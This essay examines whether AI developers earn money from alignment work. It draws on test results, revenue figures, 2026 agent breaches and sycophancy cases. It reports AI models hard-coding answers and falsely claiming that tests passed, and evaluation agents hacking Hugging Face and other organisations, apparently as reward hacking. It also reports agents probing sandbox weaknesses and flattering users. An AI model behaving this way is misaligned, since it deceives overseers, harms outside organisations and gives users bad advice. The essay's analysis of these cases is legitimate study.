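Developers already present reduced cheating as a product improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. In their system card, a document describing tests of the models' abilities and safety, Anthropic reported that the two models hard-coded answers 67% and 69% less often, on average, than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hard-coding means writing a program that returns the value a test expects without working it out.

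In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had to write a program to calculate integrals, but one of the supplied tests had the wrong expected answer. Sonnet 3.7 made the program return the wrong number for that test and reported that all the tests had passed, even when the prompt included instructions not to hard-code answers and to report incorrect tests. With the same prompt, Opus 4 left the correct program alone and reported the faulty test.

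The average combines several measures. The figures are percentages of attempts in which the model cheated:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems prone to cheating, judged by a classifier | 44 | 9 | 4 |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23 | 13 | 12 |
| Impossible tasks | 78 | 51 | 51 |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80 | 19 | 7 |
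| First training environment | 54 | 15 | 13 |
| Second training environment | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Anthropic ran all these tests itself. It chose the problems in the first two rows partly because Sonnet 3.7 had tended to cheat on them, which probably exaggerates the improvement. It later corrected Opus 4's rate on impossible tasks when given the instruction from 5% to 19%. With that correction, the simple average of Opus 4's six rates is 61% lower than Sonnet 3.7's, so the published 67% may predate the correction. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 69%, which matches the published figure.

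The improvement still looks real, and the fourth row probably matters most to customers. A few sentences of instruction reduced Sonnet 4's cheating on impossible tasks from 51% to 7% but made no useful difference to Sonnet 3.7's. Any customer can add such an instruction for almost nothing, but it works only if developers have trained the model well enough to follow it.

Anthropic made similar claims in 2026, when it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 failed a test of careful investigation that used misleading code 25% of the time, and that Opus 4.8 never failed it. It also called such tests "toy" evaluations that are less predictive of behaviour on long tasks, where these failures are most likely. Agents do much of their paid work on long tasks.

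OpenAI and Google make comparable claims about the models they sell. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses were deceptive in conversations meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. Google said that Gemini 3, released that November, was less sycophantic and more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

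Developers have occasionally tested one another's models. OpenAI ran its tests on Anthropic's models and its own, and found that the Claude models refused enough factual questions to limit their usefulness. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more answers when they couldn't browse the web. On tests for scheming, in which a model deceptively pursues its own aims, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, but it reported weaknesses in both companies' models. A buyer choosing an agent based on its behaviour would have had to decide whether refusals or invented answers would cost more.

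None of this gets round the confounding problem, because developers improve skill and behaviour in the same release.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible. In August, METR published an investigation which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them, which would make the attack a case of reward hacking.

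Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic in September.

The direct business consequence for both developers was delay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. The attack didn't stop Nvidia from buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, a purchase that The Next Web reported as confirmed on 3 September. Rolfes said such incidents could hurt a developer's investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. He also wanted investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit what Anthropic could earn from its most capable models.

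These breaches are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent will do harm, because they happened during the developers' own tests, and agents in a cybersecurity evaluation have more occasion to hack something than agents that process invoices. They are much better evidence about L. The victims hadn't bought the agents' services and could not have checked their work, and the agents had reached systems that the evaluations weren't meant to touch. A customer that estimates its possible loss from the systems an agent is supposed to use may underestimate it.

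### Whether fear of misbehaviour holds buyers back

Large companies have continued to adopt agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June, before the Hugging Face attack. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their company's use of AI, so slow adoption may reflect cost as well as distrust.

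Respondents to surveys about obstacles usually rank risk near the top. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as the main barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of technical limitations. But McKinsey surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, and many of them have jobs that centre on risk. Only about 8% of the organisations reported an AI incident.

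Deloitte surveyed 501 senior American business leaders between April and June. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 70% cited an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier, 72% cited poor data, and 67% cited the cost and complexity of integration. Even if agents behaved perfectly, many of these companies would still have data and integration problems.

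Companies' restrictions on agents are better evidence than their worries, because each restriction means giving up some work an agent could have done. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported in July that all the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms in its survey limited agents to looking things up. In a November study of large American companies, PYMNTS found that 89% used agents but 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval.

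Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers that appears to contradict this. More than half said that their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. The survey included older automation that follows fixed rules, and managers were reporting what they believed their teams were running, so both findings may be correct. Companies that had deployed AI quickly had evidently accepted the risk of harm. Among them, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost track of what some systems were doing or were permitted to do.

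Some buyers became more cautious during the summer. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live software with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The August survey had only 140 respondents, all self-selected, and the July respondents were a separate group. The timing fits a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but Plumb wrote that the data do not establish a cause.

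Among respondents whose organisations tested their AI before deploying it, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

Most AI failures companies report are probably not misalignment. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 51% of respondents reported at least one bad consequence from AI, and inaccuracy was the most common, at 30%, according to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*. When an agent misreads an invoice by mistake, the problem is capability, and a more capable model may be all the buyer needs. Survey answers about "trust" or "risk" can refer to such errors, to falsified records or to outside attackers, so they overstate the demand for alignment specifically.

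Companies say they value safety when they buy AI. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives and found that security, risk management and governance mattered more than cost or speed in choosing AI, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. But companies' spending plans suggest that much of the money may not go to safer models. When VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 11% chose safety and policy evaluation.

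### Permissions and human review as substitutes

If companies can get reliable agents through ordinary engineering, they have less reason to pay for alignment research. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in pilot or full use.

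Reliability was the main difficulty. Among practitioners, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, while 3% chose governance. They mostly dealt with unreliability by restricting the agent. In 68% of systems the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. People checked the output in 74% of systems. Some teams gave agents read-only access, so that an agent could diagnose a fault but an engineer had to fix it. Others made agents work in a sealed-off copy of the system, where their changes had to pass automated checks. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used models without further training.

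This could still be good business. Teams said agents that took minutes to do a task were about ten times as fast as people. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites the same study and attributes the restrictions to gaps in what models can do. On that view, companies will loosen the restrictions as models become more capable, whether or not alignment improves.

In the formula, restrictions reduce L, but they also reduce the valuable work the agent does, and human review adds to c. Suppose the invoice company lets its careless agent pay only small invoices, which make up 70% of the total, and a falsified small invoice costs $200. Each small invoice is worth $18 − $4 = $14, or $9.80 averaged over all invoices. The careful agent is worth $16 per invoice with no restrictions, so a simple spending limit cuts its advantage from $16 to $6.20. Alignment research can earn the developer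 at most what customers would otherwise lose by using controls like this one, which is sometimes a small amount.

Pan and colleagues probably make engineering look more sufficient than it is. They studied systems already in use, so they say little about tasks that companies considered too risky to delegate. They also recruited practitioners largely through their own professional networks. And some of the engineering depends on the developer having already aligned the model. Teams often restrict agents through instructions in the prompt, and the experiments with Claude 4 suggest that such instructions can achieve little when a model ignores them.

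Some of the money will also go to companies that sell the controls, and a developer can be one of them. Plumb reported that in VentureBeat's surveys, use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, even as respondents became less willing to rely on automated checks alone. OpenAI can therefore earn something from customers' distrust of agents, including agents built on its own models.

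Permissions work only if the agent can't bypass them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and GPT-5.6 Sol found weaknesses in METR's test environment. Most companies have less security expertise than OpenAI, and the agents they buy will probably get better at finding gaps. A company can cut off an agent's access to the payment system, but then its staff have to pay the invoices.

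## Whether a reputation for safety wins customers

Buyers can rarely test an agent long enough to find its worst failures, so they may judge it partly by its developer. A developer known for safety could then win contracts that its model would not have won on test results alone. Anthropic's executives have made this claim more forcefully than anyone else, and several sudden events in 2026 make it possible to compare the claim with what customers did.

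### The claim and its mechanism

At a WIRED event in December 2025, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that no customer asks for "a less safe product", according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. When a moderator at Stanford's business school asked her the following May whether safety and revenue were in tension, she said it is "really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Kahn's Fortune profile *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025) has a section headed "Safety leads to sales" and quotes her brother Dario describing "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to businesses.

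Daniela Amodei's remark at the WIRED event is weak evidence that safety wins customers. Few would ask for a less safe product, but many may accept one for a lower price, just as airline passengers accept less legroom for a cheaper ticket. Safety earns a developer money only if customers give something up for it, by paying more, putting up with a weaker model or turning down another supplier. Even so, within three months of the remark, a large customer, the Pentagon, did ask Anthropic for fewer restrictions.

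Both Amodeis have also said that safety makes business harder. At Stanford, Daniela Amodei said it is uncomfortable to tell customers they can't have a model until the company has finished fixing security problems. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff", according to Fortune (2026). These admissions are a little more credible than the sales pitch because they run against the company's interest, although Dario Amodei added that Anthropic does more safety work than its competitors.

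The executives rarely explain how safety research is supposed to lead to sales. Suppose Anthropic publishes a study of how models deceive their testers while a bank is choosing an AI supplier. For the study to win Anthropic the sale, someone at the bank or advising it has to hear about the study and take it as a sign that Anthropic's products will behave better, not just as news that AI models are deceptive. That belief then has to change which supplier the bank picks.

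The bank could stop at any of these steps, but even a small effect could be profitable. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 30% of large buyers hear about a developer's safety work, half of those conclude that its products are safer, and one in ten of that half choose the developer as a result. The safety work has then won 1.5% of contracts. A survey of market share would probably miss an effect of that size, yet 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $250 million, before the cost of serving the customers. Safety work could therefore bring a worthwhile return even if sales figures offer only weak evidence that a reputation for safety wins customers.

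### What buyers mean by safety

A company that says it wants safe AI may be worried about its data, about mistakes or about disasters.

| Meaning of safety | What the buyer fears | Who mostly bears the harm | Whether the buyer can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | The supplier or an intruder exposes its information | The buyer and its own customers | Partly, through contracts and audits |
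| Reliability | The model invents facts or ignores instructions | The buyer | Largely, in a trial |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Someone builds a weapon with the model, or the model escapes control | Outsiders | Hardly at all |

Sellers switch easily between these meanings. Kahn wrote that many business customers find it harder to get Claude to violate its guardrails by explaining how to make a bioweapon, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. A bank has an obvious reason to pay to protect its secrets, but far less reason to pay to keep a stranger from getting help with a bioweapon.

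Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. Her test was "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" This is a test of reliability, which is close to the product claim because customers can check it by using the model. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce gave a reason closer to data security, saying that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. This is the best example in Kahn's article of reputation winning customers, since the buyers acted on a belief about the supplier. But Johnston managed Salesforce's technology partnerships, and Salesforce's venture arm had invested in Anthropic.

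A reputation for safety is most useful when buyers can't check safety for themselves, so it is most useful when the safety in question is the prevention of catastrophe. But individual buyers have the least reason to pay for that kind of safety.

Surveys of buyers seldom separate these meanings. They also can't show how much safety influences a choice unless they measure how much buyers think the suppliers differ, as well as how much buyers care about safety. Suppose a buyer with priorities like those in the Tata Consultancy Services survey weights security at 45%, performance at 35% and price at 20%, and scores two suppliers out of ten on each. Both get 8 for security. One gets 9 for performance and 5 for price, and the other gets 7 for each, so their totals are 7.75 and 7.45. The buyer could truthfully report that security matters most to it, but performance decided the sale because the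 suppliers were equally secure.

Some buyers treat security as a minimum requirement and won't trade it against other qualities. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* quotes an industry executive named Nagar, who expected companies' lack of control over their data to become "the gating factor for enterprise adoption". Nagar was arguing for smaller, purpose-built models, and the prediction supported that case. A supplier that falls short of a buyer's minimum loses the whole contract, while one that far exceeds it may gain nothing. If safety works this way, a developer loses more business from a bad reputation than it gains from a good one.

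### Revenue and market share

The best sales figures are in Anthropic's filings, because a company that misleads its investors there can be sued. OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1.38 | |
| October to December 2025 | about 2.05 | about 48% |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | 132% |
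| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

The revenue figures come from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, and the growth rates for 2026 come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Subtracting the known quarters from the longer totals gives the figures for the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. Growth was unusually fast in the first half of 2026 and much slower in the third quarter, when it returned to about the same rate as at the end of 2025.

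By the end of September, Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But The New Republic reported that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, accounted for about a fifth of revenue. With sales this concentrated, a rise in revenue can reflect decisions by a few large customers more than a change in what buyers generally think.

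Another figure in the filing, net revenue retention, helps to distinguish the effect of reputation from that of experience. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year ago, including those who have since left. Anthropic's was about 900%, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about thirteenfold over 12 months. If both measures cover the same periods, roughly 70% of the revenue came from companies that were already customers a year earlier. A reputation for safety should matter most when a company buys for the first time, because after a year of use the company knows how well the model works. Reputation might still help a model spread from a customer's programmers to its legal department, but most of the growth seems to have come from customers with direct experience of the product.

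Comparisons of Anthropic with OpenAI rely on run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. Kahn reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was heading for a run rate of almost $10 billion by the end of that year, when OpenAI's was above $20 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue scales up to $68 billion. A report in mid-August put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue above $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. A jump that large in six weeks may mean the reports measured different things, or that one was wrong. Taken at face value, the figures show that Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI until the summer and that the two were about the same size by autumn.

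Older figures on business sales have similar problems. Kahn wrote that, according to data the companies gave investors in the summer of 2025, Anthropic led OpenAI in API revenue, $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. But Anthropic's filing shows that its total revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion, so the $3.1 billion can't be money it had already earned by that summer. It was probably a forecast or a run rate.

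Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, published a survey that gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputed the survey's reliability and pointed out that it had more than a million business customers, whereas Anthropic claimed about 300,000. Both sides may be right, because a supplier with a few large accounts can lead in spending while having fewer customers than its rivals.

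Spending on an independent platform is harder to dismiss. Vercel hosts software for developers. It reported that open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers were therefore sending routine work to cheap models, but evidently thought Claude was worth a high price for other work. However, Vercel's customers are software developers, who have a reason to buy Claude that has little to do with a reputation for safety.

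### Claude's success at coding

In the section of his article after "Safety leads to sales", Kahn wrote that Claude had been winning businesses "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about", mainly coding. Claude had led almost every public programming test until shortly before the article appeared, and the launch of the programming tool Claude Code in February 2025 brought in many more customers.

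Kahn's examples support this explanation better than they support the headline. Figma, which makes design software, had built its early AI features with OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude's code impressed it. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some of its office software to Claude after finding Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations. IBM valued Claude's skill with old programming languages such as COBOL. The drug company Novo Nordisk tried several models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Four companies gave performance as their reason, and only Salesforce gave security. A journalist's selection of customers is not a representative sample, but a writer with this headline had good reason to include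 more examples like Salesforce.

Microsoft's choice is particularly informative because its investment in OpenAI gave it a financial reason to stay, yet it paid a competitor because that company's model did certain jobs better. If Microsoft is one of Anthropic's two largest clients, as many people believe, then a noticeable part of Anthropic's revenue began with a comparison of how well the models worked on spreadsheets.

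Customers also move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. Anthropic's reputation covers its old models as well as its new ones, so if reputation were the main attraction, more customers might have stayed with the older, cheaper models. This argument is limited, because customers who chose Anthropic for its reputation would still want its best model. But it does show that reputation would earn Anthropic little without a recent, capable model.

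Delaying a new model is likely to be expensive for a developer that earns most of its revenue from models released within the past six months. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. According to Yeni Şafak, the company told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

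Claude also benefited from Amazon, which had committed to investing $8 billion in Anthropic and had built Claude into AWS, the world's largest cloud service. Companies that already kept their data on AWS could start using Claude easily, partly because their lawyers had already approved Amazon. From outside, choosing Claude for convenience could look like trust in Anthropic.

Coding ability and safety partly overlap as explanations for why customers choose a model, since alignment work also helps a model follow a programmer's instructions. Success at coding is evidence mainly against the claim that a reputation for safety wins customers, because programmers see the model's work every day and have little need to read the developer's publications.

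### The Pentagon dispute

The dispute with the Pentagon is a better test than any of these comparisons because it changed Anthropic's reputation but not its models. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without Anthropic's exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump issued his order to federal agencies. The government then applied the supply-chain designation, which it had previously used against foreign suppliers it feared might sabotage American systems.

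The $200 million contract was only 0.6% of what Anthropic went on to earn in the first nine months of the year. The designation threatened far more of its business, because Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said at first that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That would have cut off many of its largest customers and its cloud suppliers. Dario Amodei replied that the formal letter applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

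Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks an action while a case continues. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, so part of the penalty stayed in place. AllMind's preview of the share offering, written months later, lists the court fight among the matters investors still had to weigh.

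Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions or even several billion dollars. He had reason to give a high figure, because a company seeking an injunction must show that it will suffer serious harm without one. Anthropic still warned in its autumn prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" from the order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

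No such loss is visible in Anthropic's total revenue, which grew 144% in the first full quarter after the designation. According to Kahn, Anthropic told investors in August 2025 that it might bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026. It passed that figure with more than three months of the year left. But growth this fast could easily hide several billion dollars in lost sales, including those to any contractors that chose another supplier in March.

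The public reacted faster than businesses could. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Trump's order. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day. Anthropic said its paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. Claude did not improve between Friday and Saturday, so a better model can't explain the rush. This is the clearest evidence that some customers will choose a developer because of what it stands for.

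It is less clear how much of this had to do with safety. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of Trump's order, and many of the people who deleted ChatGPT were protesting against that. Some new Claude users were probably taking sides against Trump, and others had heard of Claude for the first time. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl a few weeks earlier, so part of the growth in subscriptions came before the dispute. The app was free to download, and its place at the top of the chart is weak evidence of how many people were still using Claude in May.

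The people who switched were also responding to limits on how a government could use the model. Those limits are quite different from data security or reliability, the forms of safety that Anthropic's business customers described to Kahn. Most of the research by Anthropic's safety teams had no part in the dispute, and a developer could write the same two exclusions into a contract without employing any alignment researchers.

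Businesses had reasons both to favor Anthropic and to avoid it. Anthropic had given up a contract to keep a promise, which ought to reassure a hospital that relies on the company's promises about patient data, but the designation ought to worry anyone who sells to the government. The revenue figures show only the combined effect of these reactions.

### Sales after the summer's incidents

Breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both became public in July 2026. If a reputation for safety wins customers, both companies should have lost sales as their reputations suffered.

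Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $5.4 billion higher than in the previous quarter, and OpenAI's reported revenue also rose. OpenAI had cut some prices by 80% in July, so its customers must have used its models much more for revenue to keep growing.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Large customers often buy under contracts that last a year or more, and a company that has rebuilt its software around one model can't replace it in a few weeks. The breaches also damaged both leading suppliers within a fortnight, so a nervous customer of one had no obvious reason to move to the other. A reputation for safety helps a developer only if it is better than its rivals' reputations. If only OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, Anthropic might have gained more. Customers may also have reacted by restricting their agents, as the VentureBeat surveys suggested, which is quicker and cheaper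 than changing supplier.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%. thezvi blamed model quality, but export restrictions may also have contributed. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to ensure compliance, Business Standard reported. It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 learned that they could lose access to it for reasons unrelated to them or Anthropic.

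The commentator expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter because Opus 5.5, released in September, seemed to be the best model available. If growth recovers while Anthropic's reputation stays about the same, that will further support the capability explanation. The evidence won't be conclusive, because Anthropic also changed a safety rule that autumn after customers complained about it.

### The data-retention rule

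When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it required customers to let it keep their prompts and Claude's answers for 30 days. The rule was a safeguard against serious harm to outsiders, because stored conversations help the company find misuse that no single request reveals, such as a cyberattack split into dozens of innocent-looking steps.

Many businesses had paid for zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store a customer's prompts and answers after the model has responded. Law firms, banks and hospitals value this because an intruder can't steal information from a supplier that doesn't hold it. To use Fable 5, these customers had to accept retention. Anthropic applied the rule wherever it offered the model, including through Amazon and other cloud companies.

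To make the rule easier to accept, Anthropic said it would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Eligible customers could also use their own encryption keys and see a log of who had looked at their data. But a hospital that has promised its patients that no outside company stores their records would still break that promise by letting Anthropic store them.

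Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private puzzles, also refused to run its verified tests on the model for fear of exposing the questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule would be unpopular with customers who had come to expect zero retention. It discussed the subject again in the risk factors on page 49 of its S-1.

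Nobody has published how much revenue the rule cost. Each ten percentage points of growth that Anthropic missed in the third quarter was worth about $1.2 billion, so even a modest effect would have been expensive, but the export order and complaints about model quality came in the same months, which makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. The company's behaviour is better evidence, because a company doesn't usually rebuild a safeguard within six months of introducing it unless objections are hurting its business. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it said would eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention. OpenAI had already adopted zero retention for its own models. By late November, Anthropic's business customers could keep prompts and answers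 on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

The customers who objected also wanted safety, in the sense of data security, and they weren't willing to give any of it up for better protection against misuse by strangers. Anthropic's reputation did not persuade many of them to let it store their data for 30 days, though few AI developers had done more to seem trustworthy.

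Once OpenAI offered strong models without a retention requirement, Anthropic could keep its own only by losing some customers to a rival. That would have made the world no safer if the rival monitored misuse less. If Anthropic can detect attacks as well from data on customers' servers as from data on its own, the complaints led it to an equally effective safeguard that drives away fewer customers. If it can't, it gave up some protection against catastrophe to satisfy buyers who wanted confidentiality. Anthropic has released too few technical details for outsiders to know which happened.

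## Where users prefer the less safe model

The customers who turned down Fable 5 objected to what a safeguard did to their data, but some users object to the safe behaviour itself. They would rather have a model agree with them than tell them they are wrong, or answer a request than refuse it. A developer that follows these preferences will make its product less safe.

### How approval teaches flattery

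Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Users may enjoy it, but it is a failure of alignment because people who ask for advice generally want good advice. RLHF can cause sycophancy because it rewards answers that people approve of, and people usually approve of an answer before they know how the advice turned out.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The developer scores possible replies with

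R = p + wu

where p is the score from its main reward model, u is the predicted chance that the user will press the thumbs-up button, and w is the weight it gives to the button. A reply that warns him of the risks has p = 2.0 and u = 0.4. A reply that congratulates him has p = 1.7 and u = 0.9. If the developer ignores the button, the warning wins by 0.3. Once w is above 0.6, the congratulations win, and training makes replies of that kind more likely. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can end up with a flattering model without anyone there wanting one.

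When a model refuses a request, the user notices the missing answer but never sees any harm the refusal prevented, so a working safeguard can look like a defect.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

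OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula above, this corresponds to w becoming too large. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

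Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' unease against its users' approval. It launched the update because users liked it, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

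This account comes from OpenAI itself, but a company gains little by admitting that it overruled its testers, so it is fairly good evidence that customers' approval can push a model in an unsafe direction. The fault lasted only four days, which could suggest that the market corrects such problems, but this flattery was crude enough for people to notice and complain about. A subtler version might have done just as well in the A/B test and stayed in the product.

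OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over a model's bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In effect, it promised to sometimes overrule its customers' preferences. ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small drop in use would make that promise expensive.

### The protest over GPT-4o

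OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the option to use the older model. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users filled Altman's Reddit question-and-answer session with complaints. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. VentureBeat reported that Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal and planned a "warmer" personality for GPT-5.

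Altman said that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. If he was right about performance, this is a rare case in which customers demanded the less capable model, contrary to what the capability explanation of sales predicts.

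It is less clear that these users wanted flattery, since people can become attached to a model's familiar manner without wanting to be told they are always right. OpenAI had withdrawn the notorious April version of GPT-4o months earlier, although the version before it was already sycophantic by some measures. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman called the old model's sudden removal a mistake, partly because some people had built their work around it. He also said users were more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

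The protesters may also have been few. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, a podcast host interviewing Altman said thousands of messages about it were arriving in the programme's chat. Ten thousand protesters would be one in 50,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in the spring of 2025. But OpenAI had earlier brought the model back for paying users, which suggests it thought some subscriptions were at stake. It then kept the model for another six months.

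### Experiments on flattery

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the effects of habit and of other differences between two models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, and the version published in *Science* (2026) adds a third.

The researchers first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

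In two of the experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either defended them or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. They checked that the flattering version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

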